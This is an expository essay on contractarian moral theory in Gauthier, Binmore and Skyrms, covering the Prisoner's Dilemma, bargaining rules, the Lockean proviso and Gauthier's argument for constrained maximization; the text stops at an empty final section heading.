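# Morality as mutual advantage in the theories of Gauthier, Binmore and Skyrms

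## Cooperation problems and the idea of morality as an agreement

Morality as mutual advantage is a family of views on which moral norms are arrangements that benefit each party to them. Rules against theft and promise-breaking are the usual examples, because each person does better in a group that lives by them than in one that does not. This can be true even if people do not love their neighbours or believe in moral truths that exist apart from human life. Thomas Hobbes gave the idea its classic form in the seventeenth century. In the twentieth, theorists developed it mathematically using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

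Three writers have developed the idea of morality as mutual advantage furthest. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people would agree on moral principles through bargaining and would then have reason to keep them. Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, traces norms of fairness to biological and cultural evolution. Brian Skyrms, an American philosopher of science, builds models of how populations come to cooperate and share without anyone planning it. All three start from the problem that people who would each gain from cooperating may still fail to cooperate.

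### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists use a number called a utility to represent how strongly a player prefers an outcome. It need not measure selfish benefit. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, points out that economists can model any consistent behaviour as the pursuit of higher utility, including that of a parent who always puts a child first. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, compares the utility scale to a temperature scale, where the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary. A higher number for one person than for another therefore does not show that the first person is better off.

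The standard example of failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, whom Binmore calls Adam and Eve, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. In Binmore's version the payoffs are these, with Adam's first:

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Eve cooperates, Adam gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Eve defects, Adam gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Adam does better by defecting either way, and the same goes for Eve. They both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by both cooperating.

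A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. (The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided players may randomize.) An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it is also the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal. The two outcomes in which one player exploits the other are Pareto-optimal because any change would leave the exploiter worse off, so an outcome can be Pareto-optimal and still unfair.

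Larger groups face the same problem. Gauthier imagines ten people who can each pay 5 dollars for one unit of a shared good, where every unit is worth 1 dollar to each of the ten. If everyone pays, everyone ends up 5 dollars ahead. But a person who expects *n* others to pay gains *n* dollars by holding back and *n* − 4 by paying. Holding back is always 4 dollars better, so ten people who reason this way buy nothing. Gauthier sees the same pattern in pollution, but not in a perfectly competitive market, where the equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal. He concludes that people who lived entirely in such a market would have no use for moral constraint.

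Binmore argues that the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma already reflect the players' decency, in answer to the common objection that decent people would cooperate. If Eve cooperates, Adam gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, which means that he would defect even if he knew she had cooperated. Someone who would rather repay Eve's trust has different utilities and is playing a different game. With these payoffs, defecting is each player's best reply by definition, and Binmore concludes that a rational player defects. Gauthier agrees that defecting is the best reply but denies that this settles what a rational player does.

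### Bargaining over the gains

In the table above, both players prefer only one outcome to mutual defection, but most opportunities to cooperate offer many such outcomes. Suppose that Adam and Eve can earn 100 dollars from a job that neither can do alone, that they must first agree on how to divide the money, and that each person's utility rises in step with the amount they receive. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. It has a set of divisions the parties could reach and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here the disagreement point is 0 for both. Adam and Eve would both do better than this with an even split, but also with a 90 to 10 split. Every division that uses up the 100 dollars is Pareto-optimal, so they cannot use Pareto-optimality to choose among them.

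Equilibrium alone does not determine how players will divide a good. In *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, Skyrms describes a form of the bargaining problem in which each player makes one final demand, and both get the disagreement outcome if the demands total more than 100. If Eve demands 10, Adam's best reply is 90. If she demands 60, it is 40. Every full division is an equilibrium, and so is the case in which both players demand everything and get the disagreement outcome.

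The result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If Adam could earn 30 dollars elsewhere, he would turn down any offer below 30, leaving only 70 dollars as a gain to share. Anyone who models morality as a bargain must therefore decide where the parties stand before they agree. Gauthier's parties bargain over principles for choosing how to act, and if they fail, they are left in a world where everyone simply maximizes their own utility. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, uses Adam and Eve's current, inefficient social contract as the disagreement point and, following Hobbes, calls it the state of nature.

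### Hobbes, the Foole and Hume

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people in the state of nature are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so the safest course is to attack first. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they live in a war of every man against every man. By war Hobbes meant a settled readiness to fight, not only the fighting itself. He held that nothing in this condition is just or unjust, but that people can reason their way to terms of peace, chiefly that each person give up the right to everything so long as others do the same.

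Promises alone will not secure those terms, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. In the table, once Eve has cooperated, Adam gets 2 if he cooperates and 3 if he defects. Eve can foresee that he will defect, so she expects 0 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes breach of covenant heavily enough that no one gains by it.

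In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes answers an objector known as the Foole. The Foole grants that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice. But he holds that each person's preservation and contentment are that person's own concern, and he asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it brings a benefit. Hobbes limits the question to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can compel performance, since without such security there is no valid covenant to break. He then argues that an act that foreseeably tends to a person's own destruction does not become reasonable because it happened to turn out well. He adds that in a state of war nobody survives without allies. Someone who breaks covenants and thinks it reasonable to do so can join or stay in an alliance only by the other members' mistake, and no one can reasonably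 count on such mistakes for their safety.

This works well against a Foole who cheats openly or often, but less well against one who breaks faith once, in secret, with good reason to expect to get away with it. Hobbes treats that breach as if it were also a public declaration. This leaves the compliance problem, which is that people who have reason to agree to a rule may lack reason to keep it. In *Contractarianism*, Michael Moehler compares three ways of solving it. Hobbes relied on an external sovereign. Gauthier revised the theory of rational choice so that agents can commit themselves. Moehler, a present-day Hobbesian, keeps the ordinary theory of rationality and looks for a principle that prudent agents would find self-enforcing.

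In the eighteenth century, David Hume explained how cooperation could begin without a sovereign or a promise. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, Hume describes two men who row a boat together by convention, although they have promised each other nothing. He thought that rules of property arise in the same way, gaining force slowly as people discover the inconvenience of breaking them. Skyrms notes that the rowers are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only one of them rows, the boat goes in circles and he would have been better off resting, but if his partner rows, he does best to row too. Rowing together and sitting idle are both equilibria, and the difficulty is getting from sitting idle to rowing together, which is better for both men.

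Hume also considered cases in which one person serves another and has to wait for the return. He argued that the second person returns the favour because he foresees the consequences of refusing. Binmore puts great weight on this passage. The penalty for refusing may be a court judgment, or only a snub or the end of a useful acquaintance.

### Contractarianism and contractualism

Hume did lasting damage to the version of the contract idea in which an actual agreement among people's ancestors still binds their descendants. He objected that the consent of one's ancestors is not one's own. Most later theorists have made the contract hypothetical and asked what people *would* agree to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, some contractarians reply that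 they never meant the imagined contract to bind anyone directly. They use it as a thought experiment to find out what practical rationality requires.

Theorists of the hypothetical contract have since divided into two camps. Contractarians, who follow Hobbes, hold that moral norms are those that self-interested agents would accept because each gains from them. They include Gauthier, the philosopher Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan. Contractualists, who follow Immanuel Kant, hold that moral principles are those that people can justify to each person as an equal. Their best-known defenders are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Such principles may lead to mutual gain, but their basis is the commitment to justify oneself to others.

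The two camps also differ over what the parties know. In Rawls's imagined original position, people choose social rules without knowing which place in society they will occupy. Gauthier objects that such people have nothing to bargain with, since nothing distinguishes them and one could choose for all. The parties to Gauthier's own bargain know their talents and interests in full, because he wants the result to be rational from the standpoint of each actual person. He does idealize them as perfectly rational and as bargaining from a position prior to existing institutions, so that neither haggling skill nor inherited privilege affects the terms.

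Rawls feared that bargaining without moral limits would give "to each according to his threat advantage". This is a hard problem for contractarians. If they put no limits on the starting position, the agreement may simply reflect who was stronger, but if they require the starting position to be fair, they seem to need a moral principle before the agreement that was supposed to produce all moral principles. Contractarians usually reply that fair starting conditions follow from rationality itself, or that an agreement would not last without them. Critics dispute whether these arguments can justify fair conditions without assuming a moral principle. Binmore borrows Rawls's original position but treats it as a rough picture of the fairness norms produced by evolution, so he does not fit neatly into either camp.

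### Three claims about mutual advantage

Someone who connects morality with mutual advantage might be making an explanatory claim, that moral norms exist because people gained from having them. They might be making a claim about justification, that this gain gives each person a reason to follow the norms. Or they might be making a claim about what morality consists in, that being a moral norm is the same thing as being a mutually advantageous arrangement, so there is no duty without mutual gain.

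One of these claims can be true when another is false, so evidence for one does not carry over to the others. A norm against stealing may have spread because it benefited everybody, but the Foole, alone with an unguarded purse, may have no self-interested reason to obey it today. A rule that conquerors imposed for their own ends may now serve everyone well enough that they all have reason to keep it. And a person could accept both the explanation and the justification for many norms and still hold that cruelty to a creature with nothing to offer in return is wrong.

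Gauthier claims that mutual advantage gives each person a non-moral reason to be moral, and that a rational morality consists of the principles that ideally rational bargainers would agree on. Binmore claims that mutual advantage explains why fairness norms evolved, and that morality is nothing more than such natural conventions. Skyrms mainly claims that evolutionary processes can explain how the norms of a social contract arise.

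Gauthier is not offering a history. He allows that his account may be largely false of actual moralities, and suggests that traditional morality may turn out to be "a ragbag of views" with no single rationale. Binmore, for his part, calls his theory descriptive. He hopes that it will help reformers, but he says that he has no moral authority behind his own hopes for society and that nobody else has any either. Skyrms asks outright whether an evolutionary theory of the contract tells people what they ought to do, and answers that it does not. (He adds that the traditional theories do not manage it either, whatever their authors pretend.)

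### Equilibrium or constraint

Binmore and Skyrms also disagree with Gauthier about where in a game to look for morality. For Binmore, a social contract has to be an equilibrium of the game people actually play, because only an equilibrium is self-policing. Legal enforcement cannot sustain a contract that is not an equilibrium, since judges and police officers are players too and will not do their duty for long if it runs against their incentives. He accepts that rational players defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and sees no paradox in it. If human life had been that game, he remarks, humans would never have evolved as social animals. But people interact repeatedly, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium among patient players who do so. So can a great many other outcomes, a result known as the folk theorem. Skyrms also expects many equilibria and thinks historical accidents determine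 which one emerges. He is less committed to the concept of equilibrium than Binmore, because some evolving populations never settle down.

Gauthier locates morality in situations where the equilibrium is not optimal. He calls it an internal constraint, meaning that it changes how a person chooses among options without changing the options or their payoffs. Hobbes's sovereign is an external constraint, since the threat of punishment changes the payoffs and the subject can go on maximizing as before. Gauthier wrote in 1986 that "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous", a claim that Binmore quotes and rejects.

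A moral act, in Gauthier's sense, is therefore not a best reply. If Eve cooperates, Adam gets 2 by cooperating but would get 3 by defecting. Gauthier once thought that no self-interested reason could justify cooperating in this case. In 1965 the philosopher Howard Sobel heard him read a paper on duty and interest, then sketched a matrix to show him that he was talking about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two years later Gauthier published the conclusion that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. By 1983 he had changed his mind, because he was now asking whether self-interest could justify moral dispositions rather than individual moral acts.

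Suppose Adam and Eve can read each other's dispositions, and each may become a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with those they expect to cooperate and defects against the rest. Two conditional cooperators get 2 each. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector recognizes the defector and defects too, so both get 1. A defector therefore never gets more than 1, and conditional cooperation is a best reply to itself, even though cooperating is not a best reply to cooperation. Gauthier stresses that reputation plays no part in this argument, which is meant to hold even for someone who knows they will face such a choice only once.

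The dispositions therefore form an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Two confirmed defectors are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to change disposition. The cooperative equilibrium also depends on the players' ability to read each other. If Eve cannot tell a conditional cooperator from a good imitator, Adam can get a payoff of 3 by pretending to be one.

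## Gauthier on the terms that rational bargainers would accept

When many joint plans would benefit everyone, conditional cooperators need a shared principle for choosing one, or they cannot predict what others will do. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier derives this principle from a hypothetical bargain. He also describes a form of interaction in which nobody would need it.

### The market as a morally free zone

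That form of interaction is the perfectly competitive market. Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, calls morality a "Visible Foot", which kicks people towards mutual benefit where Adam Smith's Invisible Hand fails to lead them there. In a perfect market, the Invisible Hand always leads them there. People own their talents, tools and materials and use them as they please. All goods are private, so nobody can consume what someone else consumes. Traders take no interest in how well their trading partners do, and no single trader can move prices. There are no externalities, meaning effects of a transaction on people who did not choose to take part in it. Under these conditions the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, and each person's income equals the value their contribution adds to total output.

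Gauthier concludes that the outcomes of a perfect market are neither morally right nor wrong, whereas defenders of laissez-faire might conclude that they are right. In his view, moral constraints are needed only when people who pursue their own gain miss a mutual benefit, which never happens in a perfect market. Changing the outcome would mean taking something from one person to benefit another, which Gauthier regards as the kind of partiality that morality exists to prevent.

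Gauthier does not think real economies come close to this ideal. Shipowners who build a lighthouse cannot charge other shipowners who steer by it, so too few lighthouses get built. A factory owner who releases waste gas does not pay for the harm to the neighbours, so there is too much pollution. Gauthier calls the other shipowners free-riders, because they benefit without paying, and the factory owner a parasite, because the owner makes other people suffer the harm.

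The argument also takes as given what people own when trading starts. A different initial distribution would lead to a different but equally Pareto-optimal outcome, and Gauthier accepts that the outcome is fair only if the initial distribution was. He proposes that people start out owning at least their physical and mental capacities, since nobody else could use these in their absence. This doesn't settle who owns land and tools, or who is entitled to the income that people earn because their talents are scarce. The ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, for example, earned far more than it would have taken to get him to play, because he could fill arenas that were usually half empty. Economists call this excess "rent". In 1982 Gauthier described rent as "unfinished business". In the 1986 book he treats it as part of the gains from living in society, which people should divide by the same rule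 as other gains from cooperation.

### Bargainers without affection

Outside the perfect market, people have to agree on terms. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, but like market traders they take no interest in each other's interests. The economist Philip Wicksteed called this attitude non-tuism, from the Latin *tu*, "you". Gauthier assumes it because he wants to justify moral requirements without relying on affection. He agrees with Kant that these requirements must hold even between people who feel nothing for each other. He does not mean non-tuism as a description of human nature, since people care about their families and friends.

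Critics have objected both to excluding the bargainers' affections and to including them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by Donald Hubin, who argued in 1991 that actual people have wider concerns than these bargainers and so may not be willing to keep the bargain. But Susan Dimock pointed out in 1999 that if a bargain takes people's affections into account, they can be exploited through those affections. If Eve's utility rises whenever Adam gets more, an arrangement that gives him nearly everything may count as a good deal for her. Dimock adds that most cultures train girls to put other people's well-being first, so women would lose most from a bargain that counted such preferences.

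### Minimax relative concession

In Gauthier's bargain, each party begins by claiming the most they could get without leaving anyone else worse off than if there were no agreement. These claims are nearly always incompatible, so somebody has to give way. Gauthier measures how far each party gives way as a fraction of what that party stood to gain:

relative concession = (maximum claim − share received) ÷ (maximum claim − disagreement payoff)

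Relative concession is 0 for a party who gets everything they claimed and 1 for a party who gets only the disagreement payoff. Changing the zero point or the unit of a person's utility scale does not change this fraction. Gauthier can therefore compare Adam's concession with Eve's without judging which of them enjoys the outcome more. His rule, minimax relative concession, selects the outcome that minimizes the largest relative concession made by any party.

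Suppose that Adam and Eve both get 0 if they fail to agree. Eve can get 10 as long as Adam gets no more than 5. Each further unit for Adam reduces the most Eve can get by 2, until he gets 10 and she gets 0. Each can therefore claim 10. The table shows their relative concessions at several possible agreements.

| Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's relative concession | Eve's relative concession |
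|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 6.67 | 6.67 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 6 | 3/10 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gauthier's rule selects the third row, where each concedes a third. In every other row one of them concedes more than that.

The best-known alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. In this example, that is the first row, where the product is 50, compared with about 44 in the third. Adam then concedes half of what he could have gained, and Eve concedes nothing.

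With two parties, Gauthier's rule selects the same outcome as a solution that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, which gives both parties the same proportion of their maximum possible gain. With three or more parties, giving everyone the same proportion may be impossible without wasting some of the gains. Gauthier's rule can then permit unequal concessions, because it limits only the largest one.

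Gauthier's argument for the rule assumes that the parties are equally rational. In the 1983 lecture, he reasons that everyone wants the best terms they can get and knows that everyone else does too. So nobody can expect another rational person to accept terms worse than any they would accept themselves. If Eve proposes the first row, she is asking Adam to concede half when nobody would have to concede more than a third under another available agreement. Adam can refuse and expect her to understand why. This argument is persuasive only if proportional concession is the right measure of how good someone's terms are, which a defender of Nash's rule would not accept.

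### The Lockean proviso

In the 1983 lecture, the parties bargain from a world of unrestrained self-interest. People there might rob or enslave each other, and those who did would then bargain from a stronger position. In the 1986 book, Gauthier removes these gains before bargaining begins, using a condition adapted from John Locke. Locke held that people may take land from the common stock if they leave enough, and as good, for others.

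Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier's proviso forbids people to worsen the situation of others unless they must do so to avoid worsening their own. A person worsens someone's situation by leaving them worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. If Adam pushes Eve into a river, he worsens her situation. If she falls in by herself and he walks past, he fails to better her situation but does not worsen it, so he does not violate the proviso. The proviso is thus much weaker than ordinary morality. Gauthier needs it to be weak because he has to show that people with no moral commitments would accept it.

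Gauthier makes his case with a story about masters and slaves. The masters realize that they spend a great deal on forcing the slaves to work. They offer to free the slaves in return for willing service, on terms slightly better than the slaves have now. Both sides would gain, and the slaves agree. But once the slaves are free they have no reason to go on serving, because only the threat of returning to slavery made the terms attractive.

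Suppose, using invented figures, that a master and a slave together produce goods worth 100. The master takes 60, the slave gets 10 and guards cost 30. If the slave served willingly, they would not need guards and could share the 30. If they bargained from slavery under Gauthier's rule, they would split it evenly, leaving the master with 75 and the slave with 25. But suppose that without coercion the master would earn 20 alone and the slave 30. Once the guards had gone, the former slave would do better to leave and earn 30 than to keep the agreement and get 25. If they bargained from what each could earn alone, cooperation would add 50 to their combined income. They would split that evenly, so the master would get 45 and the former slave 55, and neither would do better by leaving.

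The story supports the conclusion that if the strong give up their means of coercion, they cannot expect willing compliance with terms that rested on it, but not that they have reason to give those means up. In the example the master gets 60 from slavery and only 45 from the fair bargain, and would prefer the fair bargain only if guards cost more than 45. Gauthier replies that rational people dispose themselves to keep only agreements that are close to fair, so a master who relies on force loses the benefits of willing cooperation. But the figures already include that loss, and the master still does better under slavery. Whether the strong benefit from coercion thus seems to depend on how much it costs, which varies from case to case. James Buchanan, also a contractarian, accepted this consequence and let the parties bargain from whatever distribution force and defence had produced.

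Critics can also object that contractarians who adopt the proviso are assuming a moral principle, since it forbids exploitation before anyone has agreed to anything. Gauthier answers that rational people must accept the proviso before they can reach any stable agreement. But this answer can be no stronger than the argument about compliance that it relies on.

Using a person's absence as the test also raises a difficulty. In the 1982 paper Gauthier observes that someone might be better off as a slave than alone on an island, and might even choose slavery over solitude. Such a slave is no worse off than they would be if the master did not exist. Gauthier objects that the slave gets back less than they contribute. Many people would agree, but this standard differs from the one in the proviso and seems closer to a principle of fair exchange.

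### Whether rationality picks one rule

Even if everyone accepts the proviso, Gauthier still has to show that rational people would choose his rule over its rivals. Bargaining theorists usually argue for a rule by listing axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy, and proving that only one rule satisfies them all. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's share three axioms: the outcome must be Pareto-optimal, must not depend on how each person's utility is scaled, and must be symmetric. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* defines symmetry as the requirement that identical parties split the gains equally.

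The two rules differ in their fourth axiom, as the example above shows. Suppose first that there is no cap on Eve's payoff, so that she could get as much as 20 if Adam got nothing. Both rules then give Adam 5 and Eve 10, because this gives each of them half of their maximum and also maximizes the product of their gains. Now cap Eve's payoff at 10. This removes only outcomes that neither rule had selected. Under Nash's fourth axiom, removing such outcomes makes no difference, so Adam still gets 5 and Eve 10. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Eve's payoff drops to 6.67, because the most she could claim has fallen from 20 to 10. One can argue that a party's best possible outcome is relevant to what they should settle for, or that an outcome nobody would have agreed to is irrelevant. Neither view seems to be a mistake in reasoning about how to get what one wants.

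The economist Barry Nalebuff (2019) adds a reason to doubt Nash's axioms, which is that they lead to different results depending on whether the parties think about what they gain compared with no agreement or what they sacrifice compared with their ideal. Gauthier's rule avoids this problem because the fraction a person gains and the fraction they concede always add up to 1. Nalebuff puts both parties on a scale from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for the most they could gain. He shows that any solution that is the same from both perspectives must lie between the outcome that maximizes the total gain and the one that equalizes the gains. In the example, the total is largest when Adam gets 5 and Eve 10, and the gains are equal at 6.67 each. Nalebuff's requirement therefore does not rule out either Nash's answer here or Gauthier's, and other outcomes between them may also qualify.

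Philosophers also dispute the symmetry axiom. Under Nash's other axioms alone, a rule that gives Adam 90 dollars out of every 100 is as acceptable as one that gives him 50. John Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint that does not follow from rationality, so contractarians are not entitled to assume it. Johanna Thoma defended the use of such assumptions in 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

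The natural argument for symmetry does not show that rationality alone favours an even split. The argument is that two people who are alike in every relevant way will reason alike, so neither can expect a larger share. But people who reason alike could also both expect Adam to get 90, and it would then be rational for Eve to demand only 10. She could protest that nothing about Adam entitles him to more, but this shows only that they have no reason to favour the 90 to 10 split. Ideally rational people might have no way to settle the matter. An even split is easier to find and may well be fairer, but a contractarian who appeals to its fairness has assumed part of what the bargain was supposed to prove.

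Michael Moehler's theory has a similar problem, although its aim is more modest, since it offers a principle only for serious conflicts between people who share no moral ideals. The principle amends Nash's rule so that everyone bargains from at least a minimum standard of living, where resources allow. Suppose Adam and Eve are dividing 100 dollars. Adam needs 20 to live on, and if they fought, he would end up with nothing and she with 70. Under Nash's rule they would split the remaining 30, and Adam would get 15. Under Moehler's principle Adam starts from 20, they split the remaining 10, and he gets 25. Moehler thinks rational people would insist on this because anyone who cannot meet their basic needs has an incentive to turn to violence.

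Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, reconstruct Moehler's argument as a repeated game. In each round the players can agree on his principle, agree that one of them takes everything, or fail to agree and fight. Messina and Wiens produce a valid argument for the principle, but only with assumptions that go beyond the standard theory of rational choice. The example suggests why the standard theory is not enough. Adam would accept anything above 0 rather than fight, and Eve anything above 70, so both prefer a range of divisions to fighting. If each expects the other to insist on a particular division in this range, it is rational for both to accept it. Messina and Wiens conclude that Moehler can keep his principle or his purely rational starting point, but not both.

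### The 2013 restatement

In 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea that the terms of morality come from a bargain among people who each maximize their own utility. He instead described the parties as rational cooperators who, still out of self-interest, seek a Pareto-optimal outcome, one that leaves no benefits of cooperation unclaimed.

His new principle is maximin proportionate gain. A person's potential gain is the difference between the payoff they would have with none of the benefits of cooperation and the payoff they would have with all of the benefits they could possibly get. Their proportionate gain is the fraction of this potential gain that they actually receive. The principle selects the outcome at which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible.

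In the example with Adam and Eve, this is again 6.67 each, since both then receive two thirds of their potential gain. When both principles use the same starting points and maximum payoffs, they select the same outcome, because a person's proportionate gain is always 1 minus their relative concession. Koons (1994) had already described Gauthier's 1986 theory in terms of maximizing the minimum relative benefit. Gauthier changed the justification in 2013. He no longer has to show that each step of a negotiation is the best move for a self-interested bargainer, which was the hardest part of the earlier argument to defend. But he still has to explain why rational cooperators should compare their gains as proportions, when many other outcomes are also Pareto-optimal.

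In his later essays, Gauthier claims less for the exact formula. According to Hurley's review of his 2022 collection, *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier argues that any acceptable account of mutual advantage must lead to outcomes that are both relatively efficient and relatively fair. More than one rule could meet that standard. Gauthier thinks most existing societies do not meet it, because a small group of men has organized them to take most of the benefits for themselves.

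## Gauthier on why it is rational to keep the agreement

The Foole could accept Gauthier's terms and still ask why people should keep to them when they would gain more by breaking them. Once Eve has cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, whichever bargaining rule they agreed on. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier answers that people should first ask what kind of agent to be. He argues that the most successful kind will cooperate and accept 2, and that it is therefore rational for Adam to do the same.

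### The argument for constrained maximization

Self-interested people all end up worse off in a Prisoner's Dilemma than they could have been, but in the 1983 lecture Gauthier denies that this shows self-interest defeats itself. Adam does badly because Eve defects, and if he alone switched to cooperating, his payoff would fall from 1 to 0. A policy that harms a group when everyone follows it may still be the best policy for each member. To persuade Adam, Gauthier has to show that Adam's own way of choosing makes Adam worse off.

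His argument has four steps:

1. A person's disposition, or settled way of choosing, affects which opportunities they get, because other people decide how to treat them partly by predicting what they will do.
2. Other people can read dispositions, though not perfectly.
3. People with a disposition to keep fair agreements therefore gain cooperation that others miss, and do better overall.
4. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when a different act would pay better.

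Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act that maximizes their own utility, given what they expect others to do. A constrained maximizer plays her part in a joint plan if it is fair, or nearly fair, under the bargaining rule and she expects to do better under it than with no cooperation. Otherwise she acts like a straightforward maximizer.

Constrained maximization differs from ordinary prudence. Suppose Adam and Eve play ten rounds. If Adam is a shrewd straightforward maximizer, he may cooperate for nine rounds to keep Eve's cooperation and then defect in the tenth. A constrained maximizer who expected Eve to cooperate in the tenth round would cooperate in that round too. Gauthier insisted in the 1986 book that constrained maximization is not "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

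If the definition says that Adam will cooperate only if Eve does, and Eve only if Adam does, they could wait for each other forever. In *Two Gauthiers?*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1989) avoids this circle by making each person's cooperation depend on the other's existing disposition rather than on the act the other is about to choose.

The argument also leaves out other dispositions that Adam might adopt. Suppose some people cooperate with everyone. A constrained maximizer would cooperate with them, but an agent who cooperates only when the other person's cooperation depends on it would exploit them and earn more. Gauthier would need a further argument to show that this less scrupulous disposition is irrational.

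### How well people must read each other

Constrained maximizers would do better than straightforward maximizers if people could see each other's dispositions perfectly, as programs that read each other's code perhaps can, provided they could meet others like themselves. Straightforward maximizers would do better if people couldn't see dispositions at all. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. In chapter VI of the book, he works out how reliable this detection has to be.

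With the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma divided by 3, someone who defects against a cooperator gets 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3, mutual defection gives each 1/3, and someone who cooperates with a defector gets 0. In a population whose members meet at random, *r* is the share of constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*. Otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, with probability *q* she mistakes him for another constrained maximizer and he exploits her. Otherwise they both defect. The table shows the average payoff to the person named on the left.

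| | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | (1 + *p*)/3 | (1 − *q*)/3 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | (1 + 2*q*)/3 | 1/3 |

Everyone meets a constrained maximizer with probability *r* and a straightforward one with probability 1 − *r*. The overall averages are therefore:

constrained maximizer: [1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*] ÷ 3

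straightforward maximizer: (1 + 2*rq*) ÷ 3

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives Gauthier's condition for these payoffs:

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

Suppose that constrained maximizers recognize each other nine times in ten and are exploited in one of every five encounters with a straightforward maximizer, so that *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.2 and their ratio is 4.5. If half the population is constrained, constraint is the better strategy when the ratio exceeds 3, so constrained maximizers do better, averaging 0.45 against 0.40 for straightforward maximizers. If only a fifth of the population is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 6, and constrained maximizers do worse, averaging 0.34 against 0.36. The two do equally well when two people in seven, or about 29 per cent, are constrained.

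The condition also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, the ratio would have to exceed only about 1.6 in the population where one person in five is a constrained maximizer. So constraint is easiest to justify where cooperation brings large gains and the temptation to cheat is small.

Gauthier's condition ignores some mistakes. The philosopher Maarten Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation. For example, Adam might recognize Eve as a constrained maximizer while she mistakes him for a straightforward one, so he cooperates and she defects. This makes little difference with the payoffs in the table. Constrained maximizers would gain from such mistakes as often as they lost, and their average payoff of 1/2 would be halfway between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual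 defection. With other payoffs, the mistakes could matter more.

As Gauthier says, whether real people are translucent enough is an empirical question. He expects would-be cooperators to get better at reading others and at showing their own disposition, because they gain so much from it. But cheats also have reason to get better at pretending. If they got good enough to fool constrained maximizers half the time, with *p* still at 0.9, the ratio would fall to 1.8. Constraint would then not be advantageous even for someone surrounded by constrained maximizers, because the ratio has to exceed 2 in that case.

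Gauthier replies that pretence may fail, or that the strain of keeping it up may outweigh the gains. In a later essay he allowed that people can sometimes deceive each other, but argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh the drawbacks. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, asks what those benefits could be for someone whose insincere promises work just as well. He considers peace of mind and a good conscience, but thinks they are not enough for Gauthier's purposes. If Parfit is right, Gauthier's argument applies only to people who cannot rationally hope to deceive others.

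Franssen argues that even if detection is reliable, the argument fits only a single actor who joins a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational actors meet, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. The formula suggests a possible reason. It treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on their choices. In the example, people have reason to become constrained if they expect more than 29 per cent of the others to be constrained, and reason not to if they expect fewer. If they all share the same expectation, high or low, it will prove correct. So the calculation gives rational people no reason to hold one expectation rather than the other.

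Binmore's more basic objection is that nobody has shown that people can make the inner commitment Gauthier describes. People can commit themselves by signing contracts or staking their reputations, but these devices work by changing the payoffs. Gauthier needs people who keep their word when the payoffs still favour breaking it. Honest people who would feel terrible about cheating are not counterexamples, because Binmore's understanding of utility already includes their guilt in their payoffs.

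### Whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition

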